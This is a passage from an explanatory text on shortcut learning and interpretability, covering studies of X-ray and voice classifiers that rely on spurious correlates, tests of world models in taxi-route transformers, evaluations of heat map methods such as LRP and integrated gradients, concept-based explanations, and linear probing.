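Early COVID-19 detectors could use an even stronger correlate, the source of the image. Many developers took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021) recreated this situation with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and negative images from the NIH. They also built a second collection from a single region of Spain, which they expected to be less prone to shortcuts.

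Networks trained on either collection had AUCs above 0.99 on held-out images from the same collection. When DeGrave and colleagues tested them on the other collection, the AUCs were 0.76 and 0.70, depending on which collection was used for training. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing.

The Spanish test may have been harder, because publications tend to print clear cases, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. To check whether this explained the gap, DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, and it was no smaller for simpler networks.

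They then tested one correlate, the small markers that distinguish left from right, by swapping only those markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's estimated probability that the negative image showed COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four of those swaps raised the estimate more. So the network was responding to the marker and not just to the editing.

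For the positive image, the estimate fell only from almost 100% to about 99%. Something else in the image still supported the answer, possibly signs of disease or other correlates. An edited pair gives strong evidence that a network uses the edited feature, because only that feature differs between the two images, but it doesn't show what else the network uses.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a good score in a new hospital can come from a shortcut. Even in images from new hospitals, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both the training hospitals and the new one, a network that relies partly on sex will do better than chance in both. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise every hospital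 in a study to collect both positive and negative images. This prevents a network from inferring the diagnosis from the hospital alone, but the network can still use the patient's sex.

### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. Hospitals everywhere do this, so testing a network at a new hospital may not reveal that it detects drains instead of the pneumothorax itself.

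*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a radiologist found this correlate by reviewing a network's mistakes. The radiologist noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, and then labelled the pneumothorax images by whether they showed one. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall AUC of 0.87 had hidden this difference because 80% of the cases had a drain. The cases without a drain were also the ones where detection mattered most, since an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal and a treated one is usually harmless.

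The gap might also arise because cases without a drain are harder to see or more often mislabeled. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that both problems lower performance in other groups of X-rays. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence that the drains matter, reporting that networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. Harder cases or wrong labels would not easily explain the higher scores for patients with a drain but no pneumothorax. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) tested another network and found a smaller gap between cases with and without a drain, 0.85 against 0.77.

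*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports a less clear result for MedCLIP, a medical model trained on both images and text. Simple classifiers that read the model's activations detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.840 in images with drains and 0.812 in images without. A model could rely heavily on drains and still show such a small gap, because the researchers also sorted the images without a pneumothorax by drain, so a drain could not help separate the sick from the healthy within either group. The sorting was also unreliable. An automatic system had labelled the images without a pneumothorax, and three of the five images that the researchers inspected had a drain despite the label "no drain".

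Comparisons between subgroups generally need this kind of care, because the groups may differ in more than one respect. When *Slicing Through Bias* compared results for men and women, it also used a test set with equal proportions of drains in both groups. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) used the same mix of findings and labels for every demographic group, so that a gap could not come from one group having different diseases. It found that good average scores hid failures on particular diagnoses.

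Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods for correcting shortcuts and ran into two practical obstacles: labels for the correlate rarely exist, and the cases in which the correlate and the answer disagree are often too few to measure performance reliably. The lamplight collection, for example, has only 20 photographs of cats in daylight. If a detector recognises 10 of them, its true success rate on such photographs could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

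### Silence that predicts a diagnosis

Researchers can also remove the intended feature from sound recordings. Several groups train classifiers to detect illnesses from a person's voice. Jouaiti and Ma cite a result by Y.-L. Liu and colleagues, who detected Alzheimer's disease in a widely used collection with nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent parts of the recordings. To see how common this is, Jouaiti and Ma cut the speech out of five other collections and trained classifiers on what was left.

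They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of flagged people who have the condition with the share of people with the condition who get flagged. A perfect score is 1. The ranges below cover three ways of turning the sound into numbers, all without noise removal.

| Collection | What the classifier predicts | F1, full recording | F1, silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria, a speech disorder | 0.72–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 |
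| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.69–0.75 | 0.65–0.71 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74–0.87 | 0.46–0.59 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 0.68–0.85 | 0.71–0.89 |

In four of the five collections, silence was about as useful as the full recording, or more useful. But Jouaiti and Ma don't report what a classifier would score without using the sound. That baseline matters a lot for depression, because 209 of the 275 people in that collection were not depressed. A classifier that always answers "not depressed" would have a weighted F1 of about 0.66 on a group with this mix, so some of the depression classifiers may have learned almost nothing from either the silence or the full recordings.

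The dysarthria scores are well above chance, but the collection has only 15 speakers, and only three of them were in the test group. NeuroVoz is more convincing, with 112 speakers divided almost evenly between patients and healthy people. Everyone was reportedly recorded with the same equipment in the same surroundings, so the useful information in the silences may not come from the microphones. It could come from breathing, or from faint speech that the software failed to remove.

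These results show that the silences contain information about the diagnosis. A classifier trained on full recordings might still not use that information, and Jouaiti and Ma don't claim that all of the performance comes from such cues. Swapping the silences between patients' and healthy people's recordings would test more directly whether the classifier uses them, just as swapping the markers did with the X-rays.

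### Taxi rides and planets

Researchers sometimes know exactly what function a sequence-continuing network should compute. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride had a start, a destination and a list of turns, and the network had to predict the next turn. The street map, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, determines which turns are possible. The networks proposed a possible turn almost 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route.

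Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to explain why a high rate of legal moves is weaker evidence than it seems. Players drop discs into seven columns until they are all full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A test of single moves therefore barely distinguishes this program from one that keeps track of the board.

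So Vafa and colleagues tested longer sequences. Two routes that end at the same intersection should allow the same onward journeys, and routes that end at different intersections should allow different ones. The networks often failed these tests. The researchers also drew the map implied by a network's routes, and it contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. The networks' route planning broke down when detours were forced. The researchers concluded that the networks were far from recovering the street map.

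Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a different conclusion after finding an accurate map in the activations of one of these networks. For 99.6% of intersections, the researchers could tell from the activations, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. They could also change the encoded position to one next to the destination, and the network would then choose the turn that led from there to the destination. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, though a single success is a lenient standard.

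Beckmann and colleagues traced the impossible turns mainly to a weak signal for the network's current position. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation, so when the position signal weakens, the patterns for other intersections interfere with it. This was more likely on the test rides because their starts and destinations were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. Rides with forced detours differed even more from the training conditions, and the network made an impossible turn on 25.6% of them. Strengthening the position signal made such turns less likely.

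They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the test in which both routes end at the same intersection. The activations encoded the correct shared intersection in every pair, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test. The failures mean that nobody should rely on this network for unusual journeys, but they don't show that its map is wrong. Behavioural tests can show that a network doesn't compute the intended function on some inputs without showing which part of the mechanism is at fault. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) keeps the test trips within the range of the training trips, so that trouble planning long routes isn't mistaken for an error in the map.

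*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), the follow-up to the taxi study, describes a network that learned to predict the paths of planets accurately. The researchers tested whether it had also learned Newton's mechanics, in which the gravitational force depends on the masses and the distance between them. If it had, it should have extended a small amount of new information in line with Newton's laws, but it didn't. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions of the forces, they got a nonsensical law.

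Predicting orbits accurately doesn't require Newton's law. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force, and a network could also predict orbits without computing forces. If the designers only want to predict orbits, such a network may compute their intended function. The force test matters if they want to use the network on problems that require the law itself. The taxi dispute is also a reason for caution, because a network might contain useful information about forces but fail to use it on an unfamiliar task.

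### Correlates nobody thought of

Each of these tests can rule out only the correlates it varies, and designers usually vary the ones they have thought of. Even data from a single hospital can contain correlates they have missed. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues' network could tell portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers learned only later, by looking through the images, that the emergency department used a different manufacturer's machines and stored its images with light and dark reversed.

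Other correlates are harder to see. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray can serve as shortcuts for detecting COVID-19. Hospitals normally sort test results by recorded attributes such as age and sex, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image. Tests designed to exclude shortcuts can contain them too. The Winograd Schema Challenge was a set of language puzzles intended to require common sense, but after models did suspiciously well on it, researchers found more shortcuts than its designers had expected.

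Designers can search for correlates without naming them first. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a program to group the pneumothorax images by the network's activations, then compared a group with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, so anyone comparing them would have had a good chance of noticing the drains. The method didn't produce a useful separation on a collection of bone X-rays. It also depends on a person recognising what the images in a group have in common, which is easier for a drain than for a slight difference in sharpness.

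A broad test varies many things at once, including things nobody has listed. Images from 20 hospitals, for example, differ in their machines, staff, patients and software. Geirhos and colleagues list several test sets that deliberately add variety. One applies 15 kinds of corruption to ordinary photographs. Another, ObjectNet, controls the background, rotation and viewpoint of objects so that researchers can separate their effects.

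This reply is strong, and we can quantify it. Suppose designers choose 20 hospitals at random from all those that might use a detector, and it works well in every one. They can then say with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for random test cases without an error, that it fails in fewer than about 14% of all such hospitals, whatever correlates cause the failures. A million images from one hospital would not support that claim, because the bound depends on how many hospitals were sampled. To get it below 1%, they would need about 300 hospitals.

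Testing at many hospitals doesn't expose a correlate that is the same in all of them. A network that looks for chest drains could do well on average in all 20 hospitals, because doctors in all of them use drains. Zech and colleagues warn that if an emergency department relied on such a network, it could miss patients whose pneumothorax hadn't been treated yet, because they would have no drain. A test on untreated patients would reveal the problem, but someone has to think of running it.

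## Heat maps and what an image classifier relies on

Altered test images can expose only the correlates that someone thought to alter. A heat map can reveal others, because it scores each part of an image by its supposed importance to the network's answer. A designer who had never thought of chest drains might notice a bright streak along one. Dietterich's group found the bubbles in its insect photographs this way. But when researchers tested heat maps on networks whose shortcuts they already knew, the maps often missed the shortcut or highlighted something the network was not relying on.

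### How a heat map is computed

The simplest heat maps show the gradient, which is how fast the network's score for a class, such as "cat", would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. The gradient can mislead when a clue is already so strong that more of it makes no difference. Suppose the score depends on a single value *x* and rises with it until *x* = 1, then stays constant. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* is responsible for the entire score.

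Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path. The path starts at a baseline image *x*′, usually a black one, and gradually fades in the real image *x*. The importance of pixel *i* is

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*xᵢ* − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*xᵢ*] dα

where *f* is the network's score for the class and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying by *x* − *x*′ = 2 gives 1, the whole score. With many pixels, the importances add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). The formula also implies that a black pixel gets no importance if the baseline is black, even if the network relies on that pixel being dark.

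Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. Each unit divides its share of the score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If one input contributed 3 and another contributed 1, the first gets three quarters. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, give the rule as

*Rᵢ* = Σⱼ [*zᵢⱼ* / (*zⱼ* + ε·sign(*zⱼ*))] *Rⱼ*

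Here *Rⱼ* is the relevance of unit *j*, *zᵢⱼ* is the activation of unit *i* times the weight connecting it to *j*, and *zⱼ* is the sum of these contributions. The small number ε prevents division by almost zero. A second version, LRP-αβ, handles positive and negative contributions separately.

These are well-defined calculations, but a pixel's high score isn't enough to show that the network relies on what the pixel shows. Researchers at first judged heat maps largely by whether they looked right. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes the problem with this. If a map highlights the cat, people tend to conclude that both the map and the network are working, though the network might be using something else. If the map highlights the sofa, they can't tell whether the network or the map is wrong.

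### The photographer's mark on the horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) made heat maps popular as a way to find shortcuts. The title refers to a horse that appeared to understand spoken questions but was responding to the questioners' facial expressions (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

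Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a standard photograph collection. The classifiers scored 80.5 and 81.6 out of 100 at finding horses. But on some horse pictures, one classifier's LRP heat map was brightest in the bottom left corner, where the picture had a photographer's copyright mark. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a mark, and nobody had noticed the marks in almost ten years of using the collection.

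The classifier that relied on the mark was an older kind of model, although people often describe it as a neural network. It summarises small patches of the picture in a list of numbers called a Fisher vector, then computes a weighted sum of them. Without the mark, this model no longer recognised the horse. When the researchers pasted the mark onto a picture of a sports car, the model's answer changed to "horse". They also tested a neural network. Its heat map highlighted the horse and rider, and its answer hardly changed when they cut out the mark. These edits are much stronger evidence of what each model relied on than the heat maps, though the Fisher-vector model's heat map had shown the researchers where to cut.

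The neural network also relied on a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a program to group similar heat maps so that they wouldn't have to inspect thousands by eye. One group of aeroplane pictures had high scores along the borders, where software had added padding to make the pictures square. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and changing it strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this pattern when they looked through the maps themselves.

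### Huskies, wolves and snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a flawed classifier that told huskies from wolves by detecting snow, to find out whether people would notice the fault. They picked 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from one of Google's image networks. Popular retellings wrongly say that the researchers discovered the fault from a heat map after building a network to tell the animals apart.

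The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Then they saw the same pictures with only the regions that most influenced the classifier's answer. LIME, the method used to find these regions, hides different parts of a picture and fits a simple formula to the changes in the answer.

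| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have helped, though some of the improvement may come from looking at the same pictures a second time. The experiment also didn't include a classifier without the fault for comparison, so we don't know how often students would have wrongly blamed the snow. Retellings tend to omit that the fault was deliberate. For example, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites the experiment as showing that one of Google's networks relied on snow.

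Ribeiro and colleagues also tested explanations on a fault they had not created. They trained two text classifiers to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. One did better on the ordinary test (94.0% against 88.6%) but worse on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%), because it relied on features such as message headers. People without machine learning expertise who saw which words each classifier used were good at picking the one that worked better on the web pages. Their task was easier than judging a single image classifier from heat maps, because they could compare two classifiers and because irrelevant words are easier to recognise than irrelevant pixels.

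### Watermarks that the network did not use

The horse and husky examples don't include heat maps from networks that ignore the mark or the snow. Clark and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their February 2026 study. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs, and trained 25 networks on each version. In the first, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a pale, translucent watermark near the top. In the second, half of the dog photographs and half of the cat photographs had it. The third had no watermarks.

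The networks from the first version learned to use the watermark. Their AUC, multiplied by 100, was 92.3 on similar pictures but 79.0 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks from the second version scored about 89 on both sets of pictures.

Clark and colleagues then computed heat maps for the same test photographs with and without the watermark. They used five methods: integrated gradients, a related method called Gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, which runs the network's layers roughly in reverse. For each map, they divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average importance of all pixels. The table gives this ratio for cat photographs with the watermark.

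| Method | Trained with watermark on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Trained with watermark on half of each | Trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter, no network involved | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

In cat photographs without the watermark, the same pixels had ratios between 0.99 and 1.24. The presence of a watermark in the photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. In a comparison of the first two groups of networks, whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a network at all, produced similar ratios.

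At least some of the high ratios in the last column reflect a real effect of the watermark on the networks' answers. The scores of networks that had never seen a watermark dropped from 89.8 to 84.7 when most of the dogs and few of the cats had one. The middle column is the fairer test, because the watermark hardly affected the scores of the networks there. Those networks might still have used the watermark's pixels harmlessly, to subtract the mark from the picture underneath. But if that were the main reason for the highlighting, the ratios should be higher in the middle column than in the last one, and they are lower.

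Clark and colleagues also retrained the networks with the brightness scale reversed, so that 1 was the darkest value and 0 the lightest. The pictures contained the same information and the networks did equally well. Yet Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark's pixels less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent, and so did integrated gradients for the two groups of networks trained with watermarks. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's value, which may explain its result, since the reversal had given the pale watermark low values.

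### Lightness as the correlate

The second study by Clark and colleagues used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. They darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. In this experiment, the score fell from 96.8 to 64.3 without the correlate.

Lightness affects the whole picture, so a bright patch on a heat map can't reveal that a network relies on it. The researchers therefore described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation, and measured how much of the importance each method assigned to lightness. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in light pictures than in dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. A method that tracked what the networks had learned should have given lightness equal importance in both, because dark pictures indicated "animal" as reliably as light ones indicated "vehicle".

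Only deconvolution gave lightness slightly more importance in both dark and light pictures, and it did so only for networks that had learned to use lightness. But in the watermark study, deconvolution barely distinguished informative from uninformative watermarks. LRP-αβ distinguished them best, with 2.11 against 1.77, but failed on lightness, so a designer would not have known in advance which method to trust.

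Clark and colleagues tested one standard type of image network and left the heat map methods at their default settings, so other networks or settings might do better. They controlled only the watermark and the lightness, and the heat maps may have given the animals at least as much importance as the watermark. They also ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the answer. Maps that keep this distinction might separate the groups better.

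The differences between the first two columns of the table are small but statistically reliable, so heat maps carry some information about what a network learned. Someone with dozens of networks of each kind could detect these differences. But a designer normally has one network, looks at a few maps, and can't tell which column a ratio of 1.8 belongs in.

Clark and colleagues suggest that LRP may have highlighted the copyright mark in the horse pictures because it stood out. Even if so, the cutting and pasting show that the Fisher-vector model relied on the mark. There is also some evidence that LRP highlighted the mark because the model relied on it, since LRP did not highlight the mark when Lapuschkin and colleagues applied it to the neural network. But they used different versions of LRP for the two models, which could account for part of the difference.

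### Planting a cue to test the method

One simple way to test a heat map method before relying on it is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and see whether the map changes. A map that stays the same can't be showing what the network learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that some methods may have failed this kind of check because of the tasks researchers chose for it.

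Another common check is to remove the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the network's answer changes. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that this check can fail when a picture contains two clues and either one is enough for the network to output "yes". Removing one clue doesn't change the answer, so the check wrongly counts that clue as useless.

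Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" on networks that are certain to use a known cue. They scrambled the labels as well as adding a watermark to one class, because with the watermark alone a network could still classify the pictures by the animals in them. If each label in a two-class task stays the same with probability *r* and flips otherwise, a network that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most *r* or 1 − *r*, whichever is larger, which is 50% at *r* = 0.5. If the researchers then add a cue to all the pictures with one of the new labels, a network that reaches 95% must be using the cue.

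They trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, with five kinds of cue: a watermark, blur, noise, or a change of brightness or hue. In the 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, nearly all the importance should have fallen on the altered area. The best method, SHAP, gave it 69% on average. Random scores would have given it 40%, because the area covered 40% of the picture. The methods were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that a network was responding to its absence. SHAP also worked better on more visible watermarks, although designers most need help with the ones they would overlook. In MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*, Booth gives image resolution as an example of a cue that people may not be able to see.

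A dry run also needs networks that ignore the cue, because otherwise a method that highlights every watermark would pass. Adebayo and colleagues included both networks that relied on a cue and networks that ignored it. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding it switched the answer to the cue's matching class in more than 85% of the pictures. For the networks that ignored the cues, the figure was below 10%.

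They then measured how closely each heat map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the cue, where 1 is a perfect match. For the tag on hand X-rays, the four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 on networks that relied on it, but still scored 0.46 to 0.61 on networks that did not use it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map matched the ideal map slightly better when the network did not use the tag (0.76) than when it did (0.71). None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

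Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). When the classifier relied on a planted cue, people who saw no explanation gave it a median rating of 4. People who saw heat maps gave it a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible cues. The heat maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject a classifier that should not have been used. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way of comparing explanation methods and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective at detecting cues nobody knows about.

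Researchers have also used planted cues in testing self-driving software. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a network relies on the same things in a real street scene and in its simulated copy. A program searches for a small change to the image that shifts the network's output, such as the predicted steering angle, by a set amount, and a map shows where the image had to change. Across three driving tasks, agreement between the outputs was a poor predictor of agreement between the maps. To check that the maps measured something real, the researchers planted a known difference in mechanism, which showed up in the maps but not in the outputs. They describe the method as a diagnostic, not a certificate of safety.

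A successful dry run is evidence that the method can detect cues similar to the planted one. If the cue was a bright logo, the method may have passed only because logos stand out. Clark and colleagues therefore call for tests with cues that blend into the picture.

### Explanations in terms of concepts

A heat map highlights a region of an image but doesn't show which of the region's properties matters to the network. If a map highlights a skin lesion, the network might be using the lesion's colour, outline or texture. Concept-level methods instead measure how much the network's answer depends on a named property, such as "striped". In the best-known version, TCAV, a designer collects pictures with and without the property and finds a direction in the network's activations that separates the two sets. The method then measures how the answer would change if the activations moved slightly in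 that direction.

In the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes and raised fewer false alarms than heat maps. People who saw its results and had been warned about possible cues gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 2, and they were the only group to reject it. But TCAV also missed the blur, and it could detect a cue only if someone had named it as a concept to test.

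Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, reduce the need to guess by testing about 20,000 common English words plus medical terms. A separate model trained on images and captions rates how well each word fits each picture. For each word *k*, the method then finds the direction *vₖ* in the activations that best predicts these ratings, and computes

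ψₖ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ ∇*S*(*aᵢ*) · *vₖ*

where *aᵢ* are the activations for picture *i*, *S* is the score for an answer such as "malignant", and *N* is the number of pictures. A large positive ψₖ means that moving the activations towards the concept would raise the score.

Janizek and colleagues first tested their method on artificial pictures of simple shapes. For six of eight pairs of properties, such as square and circle, ψ agreed fairly well with the effect of changing the property. It failed for left and right and for top and bottom, which heat maps are better suited to show. In another test, a property that had counted against an answer in training appeared together with that answer in the pictures used for the analysis. The method still got the direction of the property's effect right 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that only correlated properties with the model's outputs.

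They then applied the method to OpenFlamingo, a model that takes both text and images, and asked it whether skin lesions were malignant. Two of the concepts that raised the score were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (spots caused by bleeding under the skin). The pictures that best matched these concepts showed the purple ink doctors use to mark lesions for biopsy, the same correlate as in the commercial skin-cancer classifier that Branwen discusses. To confirm this, the researchers drew purple dots on generated pictures of plain skin. The dots raised the model's probability of "malignant" on darker skin whether or not its instructions included example cases, but on lighter skin only when they included none.

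The ranking also suggested that a version of the model gave lower probabilities of malignancy to lesions on the face and scalp. Generated pictures of faces and scalps did get lower probabilities than pictures of plain skin, but they may have differed in other ways too, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the dots. The scalp effect appeared in the ranking under the word "hair". As with the ink, the researchers had to look at the matching pictures to work out what the word referred to before they could design the test.

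## Information a network holds and information it uses

TCAV and the concept ranking both begin by locating a property in a network's activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from activations. Probes also work on networks that process text or games, and researchers can train one for any labelled property.

To build a probe for lamplight in the cat detector, a researcher labels some photographs as lamplit or not, runs them through the finished detector, and records the activations at one layer. The detector's weights stay fixed throughout. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the label from the recorded activations alone, and tests it on photographs kept out of its training. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes

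softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations, *A* and *b* are the weights that the probe learns, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A nonlinear probe has one or two layers of units in between.

Even if the lamplight probe turns out to be 95% accurate, the detector may not use lamplight to find cats. Likewise, an accurate probe for ears would not show that the detector uses ears. The probe may have learned to compute the property itself from other information in the activations. Even if the activations do represent the property, the detector's answer may not depend on it.

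### How much of the work the probe does

A classifier trained directly on pixels can learn to recognise cats, but its success doesn't show that any recognition happened before the classifier was applied. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if activations preserve all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them.

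Hewitt and Liang used a control task to test probes on ELMo, a language model popular at the time. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and used that label wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, since the researchers had made them up, so the probe could do well only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They call the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task its selectivity.

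| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because the same probe did almost as well on meaningless labels. The linear probe's score is more informative, though that probe also memorised a lot. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that individual words are easier to identify there.

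*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control tasks, which test a probe on random labels, measure the probe alone. The activations contain the identities of the words, so they also contribute to the score. One probe in the paper scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how much information it takes to describe both the probe and the labels, so that a probe that memorises gets a worse score.

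A control also has to preserve any other signal the probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a language model's written-out reasoning lead to the right answer when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, with an average AUC advantage of 0.284 for one of the two models and 0.263 for the other.

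### Properties the task never needed

If a probe passes these checks, the property is in the activations. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether that means the network needed it. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense, using sentences in both tenses.

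For one typical network, the probe was 82.8% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. When the researchers trained the same type of network on an equal amount of ordinary data, the probe was 82.9% accurate. Results for singular and plural nouns were similar.

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the network's input. The researchers had taken these from an earlier system trained on other text. With random embeddings, the probe's accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, but it again hardly depended on whether tense had varied in training.

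Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network had to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the answer. A probe could still detect whether a string contained it, with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

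The cat detector could easily hold information about lamplight without using it. Lamplight changes the pixels and the pixels change the activations, so some trace of it will probably remain even in a detector that recognises cats by their shape. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, mention a parallel in neuroscience. Researchers can read the category of an object from activity across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

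### Erasing a property

A more direct test is to remove the property from the activations and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, which predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the direction it used. For a single direction *w* of length 1, the new activations are

*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*

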